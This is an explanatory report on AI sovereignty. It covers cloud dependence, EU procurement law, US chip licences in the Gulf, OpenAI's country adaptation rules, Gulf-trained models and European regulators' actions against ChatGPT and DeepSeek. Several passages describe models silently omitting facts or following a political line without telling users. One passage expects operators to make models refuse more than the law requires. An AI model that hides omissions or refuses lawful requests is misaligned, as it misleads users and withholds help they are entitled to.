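Companies also sell sovereign clouds, which are designed to be subject only to the law of the country or bloc that uses them. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, describes a buyer's guide from the research firm theCUBE that graded 40 such services from seven very large cloud companies on where the data centres are, who operates them, whose technology they use, whose law applies and who finances them. Most providers did well on location, but none had an answer to the CLOUD Act. Location can also mislead buyers about who runs a service. The guide's lead analyst gave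 the example of a German customer of Amazon's Frankfurt region, whose emergency alert at night might go to an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad. Amazon also runs a separate sovereign region in Brandenburg staffed by EU citizens, but its parent company is still American.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, worry that sellers will end up defining what sovereignty means. They compare the deals with Western oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East, under which a foreign company controlled the resource while the host government held formal authority over the land. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since AI companies come to sell something rather than to take a resource out of the country. Even so, it suggests that buyers can ask what any sovereign cloud could still run the day after the seller left.

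### The court's new software

For most of its history, the International Criminal Court gave little thought to its suppliers' nationality. Herman von Hebel, its chief administrator from 2013, recalls that the court wanted to replace paper with efficient digital tools on a budget that member states refused to raise. After the first sanctions, staff began making backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court.

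On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk on about 1,800 workstations. ZenDiS, a company the German interior ministry founded in 2022, develops openDesk to help public bodies escape their dependence on individual technology suppliers, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. The court now relies on a German state company instead of an American private one. But openDesk is open source, so if the German government stopped supporting it, the court could keep running its existing version and hire someone else to maintain it.

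Office software is easier to replace than the systems that hold the prosecutor's evidence. The prosecutor's office stores and searches its evidence with RelativityOne, from a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022, and with eVault, from a Boston company. Victims and witnesses submit information through a website, and AI helps staff sort it. Microsoft helped design and build the whole system. JusticeInfo found in 2026 that the court was still using Microsoft and that nobody outside the court knew how far its move away from Microsoft had got.

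The prosecutor's office shows why such dependence could affect the content of answers as well as access. Suppose the software that ranks submissions contained a model that tended to miss reports about one country's soldiers. Its users would see a plausible list and have no reason to suspect an omission, just as DeepSeek users don't see the facts that the model leaves out. No one has reported anything like this at the court, where sanctions have affected only who gets the software. In an interview in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), Thorne says Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot", a place to try out measures it could use elsewhere.

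### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission has proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would reduce this dependence across the public sector. The act would also try to increase the EU's computing capacity, which the Commission considers too small. It would grade cloud services on four "assurance levels" of sovereignty. Member states' public bodies and EU institutions would assess the risks of the cloud services they use, and procurement rules would then govern which services they may buy for each kind of work.

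In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the proposed law would mostly preserve the status quo. In their reading, the Commission describes dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty but then treats it as one of information security. A buyer who follows that approach checks whether a service is safe from intruders and failures, but may overlook whether its provider has become impossible to replace. They also think the proposal's requirement that a use contribute to preserving public order would effectively exclude some public-sector activities. They would prefer governments to use their spending to build up open-source, interoperable European software.

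American industry objects from the other side. *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), by CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, asks in its subtitle for more capacity while "preserving choice". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records support from several European groups and complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that the proposal is discriminatory. Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026) had reported the same division in June.

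On 18 November 2026 the law was still a proposal. Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before it takes effect. A week earlier, lawmakers were pressing to reduce dependence on foreign clouds, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The strictness of the highest assurance level and the amount of work it covers could still change a good deal.

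The Act would not have helped any of the three customers who lost Microsoft services. The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague but is not an EU or national body, Nayara lost its email because of the EU's own sanctions, and Unit 8200 was part of a foreign military. The law is meant for cases such as a tax office in Lyon or a hospital in Warsaw losing its systems because of a dispute with Washington. No European government has yet been cut off in this way, but Khan's case and the loss of Mythos in June, days after the EU had gained access to it, make it easier to imagine.

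### Hosting at home and the model's answers

A model on domestic servers will not necessarily respect domestic values, though politicians often assume it will. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. The answer contradicted the South Korean government's position and, according to Yew and colleagues, spurred efforts to develop Korean models. Running the same weights on a server in Seoul would not have changed the answer, because it came from the model's training. The Korean developers therefore focused on training.

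The effect of hosting a model in Europe depends on who runs the servers and who holds the weights. The table shows four arrangements, all in a European data centre.

| Model and operator | Who can end the service | Who can change the answers | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model, American cloud | Operator or developer, including on a US order | Developer, and the operator through filters | Chips, weights, updates |
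| American closed model, installed on European-run machines | Developer, by withholding new versions, or slowly if the licence ends | European operator through filters and instructions, developer through new versions | Chips, weights, updates |
| Chinese open-weight model, European cloud | European operator | European operator, who must retrain the model to change its trained positions | Chips, original training, new releases |
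| European-trained model, European cloud | European operator or developer | European developer | Chips, and much of the training text |

In the first arrangement, the common one, hosting at home adds little, and the European state is in much the same position as South Africa in the Nairobi example. Domestic hosting may not cover the whole service. Milward told MPs that Azure offers about 10,000 AI services, of which about 1,800 run from Britain. British customers reach the others in data centres elsewhere.

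The second arrangement resembles the Pentagon's with Claude Gov, so a European ministry with a similar copy would be safe from a sudden cut-off. But it would need the American government's permission to receive the weights if Washington chose to control them, and it would still depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for the next version. Few developers offer such copies because stolen weights are very valuable.

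Open weights remove most of the risk of a cut-off. A hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on a rented machine in Finland chooses its own filters and instructions, and no one in Beijing or Washington can take the file back. But it inherits what the developer put into training, such as the Chinese government's line on Taiwan in R1. To retrain the model, as Perplexity did, the hospital would first have to find the affected topics in every language its patients speak. It might decide that its chatbot has little need for a position on Taiwan, which would be reasonable for many uses.

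Using a model trained in Europe, such as one from the French company Mistral, goes furthest in reducing foreign control. The developer answers to European law, and nobody outside Europe can order it to change the model's instructions. But only the developer's home state and the EU have that power, so a Polish ministry that dislikes a French model's answer can do little more about it than about an American model's. European developers also train on much text from outside Europe, so a foreign government's writing can slant their models, as it seems to have slanted Claude's answers in Chinese.

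Every arrangement still relies on foreign chips, since Nvidia and AMD are both American. An export ban would affect Europe more slowly than the loss of a cloud service, because installed chips would keep running and the effects would appear as machines failed and demand grew. Washington's November 2026 rule specifically requires licences for new chips for five countries, none of them European, so a chip cut-off remains hypothetical for Europe.

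As ProcoliX shows, a European-owned provider may also close a sanctioned customer's account. A provider that relies on American chips, banks or software could lose access to them if it serves a customer under US sanctions. A sanctioned organisation would be safest with its own machines and model weights, but it would still need someone willing to repair the machines.

### The price of independence

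*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, concludes that full independence is out of reach for almost any country. It divides AI into ten layers, including minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models, rules and skilled people, and finds that a few suppliers control parts of many of them. A state that tried to build every layer alone would duplicate what others do better, and could be left with expensive data centres that nobody uses. Such projects can also protect domestic companies from competition, or help an authoritarian government control its citizens.

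Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and some of them also donate to its co-publisher. The report discloses this and says the money did not influence its findings. The report's main conclusion would be hard to dispute in any case, since not even the United States makes all its own chips. But the report also ranks the EU's member states together as leaders in every layer except chips. That seems generous for digital infrastructure, because European companies operate few of the AI cloud regions on EU territory.

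Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead of independence. A government would list what it depends on in each layer, start with the dependencies it can afford to reduce, use several suppliers, and require in its contracts and technical standards that data and software be easy to move. This costs far less than building a domestic chip industry, but using several suppliers helps little if they all come from one country.

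The 2025 cut-offs suggest which partial measures are worth paying for. Nayara found a new email provider in days but could not reach its old messages, which regular backups on its own machines would have kept available. The court's staff had already begun copying evidence for this reason. AI services need similar preparation. An office that has written all its prompts and tests for one company's model, and has had that company adapt the model to its files, can lose months of work when the account closes. It can switch much faster if it keeps its data, tests and training examples in a form that other models can use.

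Europe also needs a model to switch to. An open-weight model on European machines would work if someone had reserved enough chips before the emergency, because every other customer of the same American company would want them once it began. The replacement would be weaker, by about eight months of progress in the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap may hardly matter for letters, translation and document searches, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against hackers who have the newest models. European agencies would still need Washington's agreement to use the tools they wanted most.

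## American chips and models hosted in the Gulf

Companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, unlike most in Europe, have needed a US licence to buy American AI chips since October 2023, when the Commerce Department extended its chip controls well beyond China. It did so partly because it feared that chips sold in the Gulf would end up serving Chinese customers. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may therefore run an American company's models on chips that the US government had to approve for export. It also operates in a country that restricts what people may say about religion and the ruling families.

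### How a licence follows a chip

American export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold. An Emirati buyer needs further permission to move it to another country, and often to transfer it to another company in the same city. BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing bureau, can also use licence conditions to exclude customers with a Chinese parent company, to require guards, staff background checks and regular counts of the chips, or to require that an American cloud company run the machines.

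BIS can't switch off a chip in Abu Dhabi, so it relies on the operator's reports, inspections and, above all, the buyer's wish for more chips. Nvidia brings out a faster generation almost every year, so a buyer who breaks the conditions is left with ageing chips and gets no replacements. This pressure works more slowly than the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a single global system. BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 in a press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion”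 Rulemaking* (2025).

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy American chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Poland, was limited to about 50,000 H100 chips or their equivalent through 2027.

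A company could exceed the ceiling by becoming a "validated end user", which meant accepting security and reporting commitments. An approved cloud company from the United States or a partner country could build data centres in middle-group countries, but had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. A company based in the middle group could apply for approval one country at a time, for up to about 320,000 H100s in each by the end of 2027.

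The US quotas regulated the location of servers more directly than most governments ever have. They were meant to keep most of the world's AI computing under the authority of the United States and its closest allies, and to stop any one Gulf state from becoming a rival hub.

The AI diffusion rule gave companies 120 days to comply, and a year for three of the security requirements (BIS, 2025). It also gave cloud companies a new warning sign to watch for when a customer trains an advanced model, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Companies never had to comply with most of this, because just before the main deadline of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial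 Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The Trump administration complained that the quotas insulted dozens of friendly countries by putting them in a second tier, and critics in the industry warned that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both objections had some merit. But under the quotas, buyers knew in advance what they could have and on what terms, whereas without them each government had to find out what Washington wanted.

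### What the Emirates and Saudi Arabia agreed to

On 15 May 2025, the day the rule would have taken effect, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres.

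The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 had already accepted a similar bargain in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes that investment as one of several deals between the United States and the Emirates.

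Approval for the chips took until November 2025, when the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals are conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) identified the GB300 as Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. Each GB300 does at least twice the work of an H100, so each company's licence exceeded the limit that the Diffusion Rule would have set for its whole country.

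The details of the licence conditions are secret. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that Bloomberg's sources declined to describe them. The public information about them concerns only security and the diversion of chips to China. Nobody has reported a condition about what a model may say, and American officials would have little reason to write one, because they expected mostly American models to run there. But outsiders can't rule one out without seeing a licence.

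Microsoft has its own US export licences for the data centres it runs in the Emirates, and said in November 2025 that they covered the equivalent of 81,900 A100 chips. An American company that brings its own chips still operates them, so Washington can give it orders about the machines, the software and the customers. If G42 buys the chips instead, Washington's only leverage over it is the licence.

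### The campus in December 2026

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It costs about $30 billion. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings providing that capacity were complete.

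A completed building may still lack chips. With cooling, a GB300 needs roughly two kilowatts, so 35,000 of them would use about 70 megawatts, a third of the first phase's capacity. Either G42 has received more licences since, its American partners have brought in chips under their own licences, or much of the space is still empty.

The rest of the plan is changing because of the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video showing a map of the Stargate site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. According to The Straits Times, the authorities now expect to spread the remaining four gigawatts across the Emirates, and are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains and air defences.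 G42 said work was going as planned.

Iran has no legal authority over the operator, the developer or the chips, but it was able to attack the servers because they were in the Gulf rather than somewhere out of its reach, such as Norway. An attack like this can take a service offline, but it gives Iran no influence over what a model answers.

Saudi Arabia is also still building data centres. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain planned more than six gigawatts of computing capacity and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from domestic and foreign investors.

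### Speech and religion in local law

OpenAI described Stargate UAE in 2025 as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values". The UAE has no political parties, and its 2021 cybercrime law provides for up to five years in prison for publishing material online that mocks or damages the reputation of the state, its rulers or its institutions. The law also covers rumours, false news and insults to religion. In September 2025 the country's media regulator said that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without approval breaks its content rules.

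Saudi Arabia's 2007 cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending material that offends public order, religious values or public morals. Its 2017 counter-terrorism law sets five to ten years for describing the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute.

These are general speech crimes, and neither government appears to have published anything like China's question banks and pass rates for chatbots. A Chinese company can test a model and know roughly whether it complies, but a company in Riyadh has to guess how a prosecutor would view an answer about the succession. No court seems to have decided whether an operator counts as the publisher of its chatbot's answers. A cautious company would make its model refuse more than the law requires, for much the same reasons that suppliers overcomply with sanctions.

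The laws also don't depend on where the answer is computed. A Dubai resident who posts a chatbot's joke about a ruler commits the same offence whether the joke was generated in Abu Dhabi or Ohio, and the Emirati phone networks can block either service. Local servers matter more for surveillance. Since November 2025, business customers have been able to keep their OpenAI data in Microsoft's data centres in the Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. This reassures companies whose regulators want data to stay in the country. It also puts the records within reach of an Emirati police order, while American investigators can still demand them from Microsoft under the CLOUD Act.

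### The ChatGPT that Abu Dhabi wanted

Albergotti (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions (*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Semafor, 6 February). OpenAI officials said it was for government use. The two companies were still settling the details. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

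OpenAI would give an existing model further training for this, because building a new one would cost too much. Further training can teach a model a dialect or, as the experiments with DeepSeek's models showed, a political position. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the Emirates. OpenAI planned to leave out content that Emirati law prohibits and to tell the user when it did so.

There is no sign that OpenAI has released the government version. According to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI and Abu Dhabi signed four agreements in November 2026. These cover an oil company's operations, software that helps officials check food imports against the rules, investment analysis, and a five-year programme to spread AI in government, business and education. The programme could well include an adapted chatbot, but the announcement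 doesn't mention one.

In August 2026 OpenAI began letting organisations in the Emirates have their requests processed entirely on chips inside the country, an option it otherwise offered only in the United States and Europe, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The service started months before the first Stargate buildings were finished, so it probably ran in other data centres. According to OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT*, it covers only one model, GPT-5.2, and excludes image generation and search of OpenAI's own index. An Emirati ministry that insists on local processing therefore gets an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began rolling out in July. Nobody has reported that GPT-5.2 answers political questions differently in Abu Dhabi.

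Seraj is the closest thing on sale to a country-adapted American model. Inception42, a G42 company, and Microsoft made it by further training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on selected Arabic texts, according to Middle East AI News' *Inception42 advances Arabic AI for enterprise with Seraj*. They offer it for fields including legal services, Islamic studies, education, media and government work. The choice of texts matters in those fields because a model trained mostly on official commentary on a family law will explain the law as officials do, even if nobody intended to slant it.

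Abu Dhabi could ask for the same changes to such products even if Stargate UAE were in Norway. It is a large customer, and MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking a further $50 billion when the Semafor report appeared. Albergotti mentions the investment without linking it to the chatbot, but a company that needs that much capital has a reason to accommodate Abu Dhabi.

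### How far OpenAI will adapt a model

On the day of the Semafor report, OpenAI set out its policy on adapting ChatGPT to different countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Adaptation may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI was already testing a version for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum.

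That is far more open than the Chinese services, where a filter may erase half an answer or the model may leave out a subject without saying so. But the promise has limits, which are clearer in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition exempts legal compliance from its rule that adaptation should never override the document's binding parts (OpenAI, 2025). A government can therefore get a subject left out by passing a law, provided OpenAI agrees to comply.

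OpenAI's rules also vary by type of customer. Some commitments cover every use of its models, including a ban on using them for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. The commitments on transparency and adaptation cover only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its models and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these commitments.

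A chatbot for Emirati civil servants might well fall into the second group. An official might ask it about the war in Yemen, where prisoners have accused Emirati-backed forces of torture, which the Emirates denies. In the consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to include the accusations or, if the law required it to leave them out, tell the user. In an organisation's version, an administrator could add a standing instruction to give the official position, and the rule on notices would not require telling the user. OpenAI would decide whether such an instruction amounted to manipulation.

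OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the company's commitment never to use its own instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which again applies to its own consumer products. OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and other matters unrelated to adapting models to countries. OpenAI could change these rules at any time. They bind it mainly because journalists and users can compare its products with what it has published.

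### Models trained in the Gulf

A government that wants its own values in a model can also train one. The Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models. For the larger models it described in 2024, it further trained the open weights of Llama 2, from the American company Meta, on Arabic text. It also trained one small model from scratch. Humain later took over ALLaM, and in August 2025 it launched Humain Chat, a public chatbot that it promotes as rooted in Islamic and Arab culture.

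Meta had no part in the retraining that produced ALLaM, and no American authority could have stopped it, but ALLaM still inherits much of what Meta's model learned from mostly English text.

The Emirates has several models of its own. In December 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released Jais 2, an Arabic model with open weights, together with a G42 company and the American chipmaker Cerebras, according to PYMNTS's *UAE’s MBZUAI Launches Fully Sovereign AI Model*. K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, followed a month later. MBZUAI (2026) advertises it as open from end to end, including the selection of its training data.

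Sovereignty in this sense depends on who made the choices about a model, and little on where it was trained. The first Jais model, from 2023, was trained on a Cerebras supercomputer in California that G42 had paid for. The suggested instructions published with its chat version included staying positive and not saying bad things about anything. An instruction like that would make a model bad at criticising any government, but anyone who downloads the weights can delete it.

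| Model | Who shaped its answers | Status in early December 2026 | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, global version | OpenAI, with planned omissions where Emirati law requires them | In use | No |
| GPT-5.2 hosted in the Emirates | OpenAI | Available to organisations | No |
| ChatGPT for the Emirati government | OpenAI and G42 | Reported in February, no sign of release | No |
| Seraj | OpenAI, then Inception42 and Microsoft | Available to organisations | No |
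| Jais 2 | MBZUAI, a G42 company and Cerebras | Released | Yes |
| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras | Released | Yes |
| ALLaM | SDAIA, later Humain | In Humain Chat | A small version |

Researchers have put thousands of politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek, but no comparable test of ALLaM, Jais 2, K2 Think V2, Seraj or the Emirati-hosted GPT-5.2 seems to exist. The laws, press reports and companies' promises make some slant plausible in the local models, but they can't show how large it is or which subjects it affects.

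Testing whether hosting location changes a model's answers would be easy for the open models. A researcher could run K2 Think V2 on a machine in Canada, ask it in Arabic and English about the succession, migrant workers and the war in Yemen, and then put the same questions to a version served in Abu Dhabi. Testing GPT-5.2 would mean comparing an organisation's account in the Emirates with one in the United States. Someone in the Emirates, subject to the cybercrime law, would have to do part of that work, which may be one reason nobody has published it.

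### The data embassy

Some governments have tried to exempt servers from the law of the country that hosts them. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a "data embassy", a server room in a Luxembourg data centre that holds copies of Estonia's most important records, such as its land and population registers. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and feared losing its territory to Russia, so it wanted its government to be able to keep working from abroad.

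International law already protects embassies, but it was unclear whether that protection would cover a rented room of servers. The treaty therefore makes the room inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's approval, or search or seize what it holds. Luxembourg gave up most of the power that South Africa had in the Nairobi example.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a much more ambitious arrangement than Estonia's server room, which stores the government's own records and does not serve the public. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use under its own law, with privileges like an embassy's. In an extended hub, a company would run the centre under the law of the guest country. In a virtual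 hub, a cloud company in Saudi Arabia would serve foreign customers, and the law of a designated foreign state would govern those customers' content.

Whether Saudi hubs would separate a server's location from the rules on its content depends on who uses the model. If an Indian ministry ran a model in a private hub near Riyadh for its staff in Delhi, Indian law would decide what the model could say, and Saudi Arabia would have promised not to interfere. A virtual hub could do the same for a bank in Paris. In both cases Saudi Arabia would be selling electricity and land, and would have little reason to care what users outside the kingdom read.

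A student in Jeddah who used a chatbot hosted in an American-governed hub would still be subject to Saudi cybercrime law, and the kingdom could still order its phone networks to block the service. It could also put pressure on the company through its local staff and its licence to sell to Saudi customers. All of this would be equally true if the chatbot ran in Ohio. As with China's chatbot rules, this leverage depends on where the users are, which a data embassy doesn't change.

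The hub would also remain subject to other countries' laws. Saudi Arabia can waive its own law but not American export controls, so Washington would still decide who may use the chips. A Chinese guest would probably be denied the best ones. If Amazon or Microsoft ran the Indian ministry's hub, the CLOUD Act would still apply to the operator, as it does to other data centres that American companies run abroad. The designated law would therefore apply alongside American law, with Saudi law partly waived.

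Guests would also have to trust the host to keep its promise. Estonia has a treaty with a fellow member of the European Union, and it keeps the original data at home. A guest in Saudi Arabia would rely on a law that the king can change by decree and on whatever agreement its own government had negotiated. Even if the guest's data were immune from search, Saudi Arabia could cut the power and the fibre-optic cables, which would run through its territory.

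## Countries that changed a model's behaviour without hosting it

A state can block a chatbot wherever the chatbot's servers are, as in the Kenyan and Saudi examples. Since 2023, several governments have blocked ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, after press reports of a data breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer without processing what its users type, so the order amounted to a ban. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

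The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds a company outside the Union if it offers services to people inside it, wherever its servers are. The regulation allows a national authority to stop such a company from processing personal data and to fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. Besides the breach, the Garante objected to ChatGPT's false statements about real people and to the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

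After a video call with OpenAI's managers, the Garante set out its terms in the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven demands by 30 April. Two more demands, an age verification plan and a public information campaign, had later deadlines. Most of the seven concerned notices and users' rights over their data. OpenAI also had to ask users in Italy their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

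The only demand about what the model said was that people be able to get false information about themselves corrected in ChatGPT's answers or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. A developer can't easily correct one fact about one person in a model's weights, but it can filter a name out of the answers.

ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with a new privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. The ban is the most likely cause, since OpenAI made the changes within weeks of losing a national market, though nobody can know whether it would have made them anyway.

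### The fine that moved to Dublin

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over the period when ChatGPT launched. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because the Garante no longer had the power to impose it. The regulator in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead, as in the Irish complaint against Microsoft. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was pending.

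The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland. PPC Land (2026), citing an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, reports that the judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Italy could act alone against OpenAI only while the company had no recognised base in Europe. The Irish regulator has used its position to restrict training data rather than what models say. In 2024 it got Meta to delay training models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year. It also took X to court that year, after which X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok.

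### DeepSeek and two Italian regulators

In January 2025 the Garante sent questions to DeepSeek, whose app had just become popular worldwide. The company replied a day later that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also denied that the GDPR applied. On 30 January the authority's staff found that the website still worked, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites the storage of user data in China, a privacy policy available only in English, and the company's failure to appoint a European representative.

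DeepSeek had little to lose by leaving Italy. Its chatbot was free, and it did not advertise there. It had no office outside China, so an Italian fine would have been hard to collect. In March 2026, more than a year after Italy imposed the ban, it was still in force, and there was no sign that it had changed the chatbot.

Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, had more success with the same company. It opened a case in April 2025 because DeepSeek barely warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. The only notice was in English and told users that answers were "for reference only". In the decision that closed the case in December, AGCM (2025) lists what DeepSeek promised:

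- a permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users to check the answers, and a similar one on the registration page;
- a further warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- terms of use in Italian, shown by default to anyone whose internet address is in Italy;
- fewer hallucinations, through cleaner training data, further training on specialised questions, and better use of outside sources.

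The authority called the Italian terms the first adaptation of DeepSeek's site to a single country. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and risked a fine of up to €10 million if it didn't.

DeepSeek's promise to show Italian terms to users in Italy makes little sense unless they could still use the website. The company was therefore negotiating with one Italian authority over how to serve users whom another had banned it from serving. The second authority asked only for a translated warning, which was much easier to provide, and this probably explains most of the difference in how DeepSeek responded to the two. The company may also have wanted a better reputation in Europe than it had in January.

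DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is less valuable than the notices. In *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (The Star, 2026), Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that changes to the page were relatively easy but that the technical improvements were "harder to guarantee". Every developer tries to reduce hallucinations anyway, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether DeepSeek made an improvement because of Italy.

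By April 2026 Italy's competition authority (AGCM) had obtained similar Italian warnings about hallucinations from the French company Mistral and from NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). It closed all three cases without finding that anyone had broken the law.

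### A pause in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it fixed its data practices, but never banned it. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. Five days earlier, DeepSeek had named a local agent and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. Existing users could keep using the app.

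The commission found that DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed to Volcano, a subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance, without their consent. It recommended that DeepSeek delete that material and children's data, find a legal basis for sending data abroad, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Under Korean law, a company that accepts such a recommendation is treated as having received an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

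DeepSeek downloads resumed in Korea on 28 April, ten weeks after they stopped. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes a new privacy policy with a section for Korea, a right to refuse data transfers abroad and an option for users to keep their questions out of training. Officials had not yet verified that Volcano had deleted the data it already held.

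DeepSeek had about 1.5 million users in South Korea and told the commission that it considered the market important. The commission made clear how the company could return, and DeepSeek could meet its conditions by rewriting its policy and adding a setting.

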